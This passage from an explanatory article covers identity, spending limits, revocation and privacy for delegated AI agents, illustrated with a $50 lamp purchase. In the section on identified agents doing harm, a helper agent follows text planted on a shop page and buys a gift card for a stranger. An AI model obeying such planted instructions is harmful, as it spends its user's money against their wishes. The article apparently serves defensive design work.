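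Narrowing each permission does not by itself limit total spending. If the agent started 20 helpers with $50 each, they could together spend $1,000, twice what the manager allowed. A single helper could also use its $50 permission repeatedly. The payment service therefore has to keep running balances. After a helper buys a $50 lamp, it would have nothing left, the agent would have $450 and the manager would have $9,950. The service also has to process orders one at a time, or two helpers could both spend the agent's last $50. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks budgets and past actions in this way.

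Other limits are harder to compare than amounts of money. The payment service can easily check that $50 is less than $500, but it may not be able to determine whether a lamp counts as "office equipment". Otsuka and colleagues note that services lack a shared vocabulary for such comparisons. They also found no production-ready standard for tracing authority through several agents in a way that every service can check.

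*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) explains why OAuth handles such chains badly. A company can nest one token inside another, but each token's contents are fixed when it is issued and don't reflect later changes in the agent's situation. The paper proposes treating each delegation as a contract with conditions that the system checks at the moment of use. An employee could let an agent read her email only inside the company's network, or edit proposals but not budgets. The design adds these conditions on top of the company's existing permissions, so the company does not have to rewrite those first.

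### What a stolen token is worth

A thief who steals the helper's token can spend at most $50, at one shop, before the hour is over. If the helper has already spent $38, only $12 is left. The company could also fix the delivery address, so that anything the thief ordered would go to the manager's office.

A thief could spend up to $500 with the agent's token, which works for at most a week. With the manager's login, a thief could spend $10,000, 200 times as much as with the helper's token. This difference is the main practical argument against giving an agent a person's password.

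If tokens are bound to private keys, a thief who copies a token can't use it without its key. Some companies go further and keep credentials in a *vault*, which makes each request on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds them. But the vault then holds every agent's credentials, which makes it as attractive to thieves as Drift's store of tokens was.

The checks can be fast. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports that one prototype for chained tokens verified them in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attacks its developer tried. At that speed, about 120 processors could check all 217 billion actions a day that IDC forecasts for 2029. But asking another server whether a token has been revoked usually takes much longer than checking a signature. The 600 attacks are also a limited test, because real attackers will try methods the developer did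 not think of.

### When the manager leaves

Suppose the manager leaves on Friday at noon and the company cancels her authority. If the payment service checks only signatures and expiry times, the helper can keep buying for up to an hour and the agent for up to a week. If the service checks with the company's server before each payment, both have to stop immediately, but nobody's agent can buy anything when that server is down.

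A common compromise is to issue tokens that last a few minutes and refuse to renew them after the manager leaves. This works less well for agents than for people, because an agent can do much more before the token expires. At one action a second, a token with ten minutes left allows 600 more actions.

Parakhin, whose work Tallam describes, proposes limiting an agent's permission by number of actions instead of by time. If the agent has to renew its permission after every ten actions, it can take at most ten more after the company cancels that permission, however fast it works. Parakhin reports that this approach reduced unauthorised actions 120-fold compared with expiry times. This requires more frequent checks, and a very slow agent might keep its permission for days, so it would be sensible to set a time limit too.

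Suppose a colleague has also given the helper $80 to buy a chair. Deleting the helper's account would stop the colleague's purchase, while leaving everything in place would let the helper keep spending the former manager's $50. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats the delegations as a network and cancels individual links. When the company cuts the link between the manager and her agent, the helper loses the $50 but keeps the $80, because the link from the colleague is still valid.

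This only works if the helper shows the right chain of statements for each purchase. If it mixed up its two jobs, it might charge the manager's lamp to the colleague. The company also can't assume that the helper has lost access to everything it used for the manager, since the colleague may have let it read the same price list.

Revoking a permission prevents new actions but does not undo earlier ones. The shop may already be packing a lamp that the helper bought at 11:55, and the helper may have saved documents it could read that morning. Zhou and Zhang warn that queued messages and copied data can outlast the permission behind them. The company needs a rule for each kind of leftover, such as honouring paid orders but deleting unsent emails.

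The company may also want some of the agent's work to continue. If the manager's agent ordered the office's coffee every month, deliveries will stop until somebody else authorises them. This is a nuisance, but it gives the company a regular chance to ask whether it still needs the agent, which is a good way to limit agent sprawl.

### An identified agent can still do harm

Suppose the helper follows text planted on one of the lamp shop's product pages and buys a $50 gift card for a stranger. Every signature is valid and the order is within every limit. Otsuka and colleagues argue that current methods identify the "container", such as a token or a running program, but not the instructions that will shape the agent's next action. Reyzelman (2026) makes a similar objection in *Intent, Not Identity*, that knowing who a visitor is isn't enough to decide whether a website should let it in.

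Supporters of these standards can reply that identity was never meant to prevent hijacking. The chain limits the loss to $50 and lets the company see which helper bought the gift card and cancel only that helper. An agent with the manager's password could have lost $10,000 and had its actions logged as hers.

Tallam adds that permissions would still matter if someone solved prompt injection completely. Suppose an employee in a team of two asks an agent about budgets. One helper reads the list of team members and another reads the team's total salary bill. Each lookup may be allowed, but the combined answer lets the employee work out their colleague's pay by subtracting their own from the total. Nobody has attacked the system, and checking each helper's identity would reveal nothing wrong.

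More precise permissions could stop some hijacked purchases. A system called PAuth works out from the user's request which actions each service should expect. If the user asked for a lamp, the shop would expect a lamp order and could flag an order for a gift card. Tallam reports that, in tests by its developers, PAuth completed all the ordinary tasks and raised a warning for all the planted attacks. This is encouraging, but several defences against prompt injection have looked nearly perfect until attackers adapted to them.

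Strict limits also hinder users. According to Tallam, another delegation system, AITH, let 79.5% of actions go ahead automatically, referred 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. That is an excellent result if most of the blocked actions were harmful, but if most were legitimate, many users would look for a way around the system.

### Why websites may not ask for labels

Labels on agents' web traffic are useful only if websites treat labelled and unlabelled visitors differently. A site that refuses unlabelled agents first has to recognise them, and an agent can pose as a person. Requiring everyone to prove they are human would make posing harder, but it would burden every human visitor and drive some away. Labels therefore seem better for identifying agents whose operators want to cooperate than for stopping the others.

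NIST says businesses may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer, especially if the customer has given the agent a password. It concludes that the secure method must also be easy to use. Few people will set up a separate identity for an agent if giving it their own password takes ten seconds.

Some websites also have a commercial reason to reject agents. Flanagan points out that an agent can compare prices and buy something without its user seeing an advertisement. If sites use labels to keep such agents out, the agents' owners will have a reason to remove the labels. Sites could instead reward labelled agents with faster access or higher request limits, which would also give operators a reason to behave well.

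Payments are a more promising place to start, because a shop may lose money when a customer disputes an order and so has a reason to ask for a signed mandate. A wiki gains much less from identifying each visitor.

### Privacy and control of the registries

A reliable identifier for an agent could be used to track its user. Flanagan describes a traveller who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only part of this information. But if the airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site all see the same identifier, they could combine their records and learn much more about the traveller than ordinary browsing would reveal.

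The identity-checking company Persona (2026) recommends that a verified person or organisation sponsor every agent. This would help victims find out who was responsible, and would also create business for Persona. However, the sponsor need not be visible to every website, because, as Flanagan notes, an agent can prove that it has authority without revealing who gave it.

One way to protect privacy is to give an agent a different identifier for each website, so that sites cannot easily match their records. But an agent that a site has banned might return with a new identifier. Another way to protect privacy is to identify only the operator, such as the company that runs the agent, and let the operator keep the record of its users' names. A website could then complain to the operator without learning which user the agent works for.

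Labelling the operator would have suited the OpenAI agents on DseWiki, because they were working for OpenAI and had no private users to protect. It works less well for OpenClaw, because someone who runs that agent at home is their own operator. The label would point to them or their household, so they would have less privacy than a customer of a large AI company.

A central registry would also give its operator power over competitors, since the operator could charge high fees or delay approval for a rival's agents. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's approach, in which agents from well-known companies might gain access easily while those from small firms and hobbyists were turned away.

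Decentralised identifiers partly address this, because anyone can create one without a central registry's permission. In practice, shops may still accept credentials from only a few familiar issuers. Web browsers also trust a limited list of organisations to vouch for websites, but some of these issue certificates for free, so even a tennis club can have a secure site. A similar free service for agents would make a limited list of issuers much less harmful.

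### Progress outside the laboratory

Suppliers have begun to sell or release parts of these designs. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform includes controls on agents' identity and authority, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). Security companies offer registries that list a firm's agents, as well as tools that issue the agents' credentials, but Otsuka and colleagues found that these products use incompatible formats. A company that buys two of these products may have to connect them itself.

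Evidence from daily use is scarce, especially for chains of agents. Tallam mentions a healthcare organisation that ran nine agents for 90 days, with each agent's credentials in a separate program. Automated security tests there still found four serious problems. PAuth and the prototype for chained tokens have test results, but these cannot show how well either would work for thousands of employees. In April, the IETF draft on agent identity still had "TODO Security" where its threat analysis should have been.

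A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), one of the organisations behind the standards, told NIST that people expect precise results from an identity system that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". NIST says companies should use the existing standards now and add to them later. That seems right for agents inside one company, where separate accounts and short-lived tokens help even if no other company uses them.

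The manager's company could get much of the protection in the $50 example without a new standard. Some banks already issue temporary card numbers with a spending limit, an expiry date and a restriction to one shop. The helper could use one of these to buy the lamp, and the company could cancel it the day the manager left. A thief who stole the number could spend no more than $50. However, the shop would not know that an agent had placed the order, and the card would not limit the helper's access to files.
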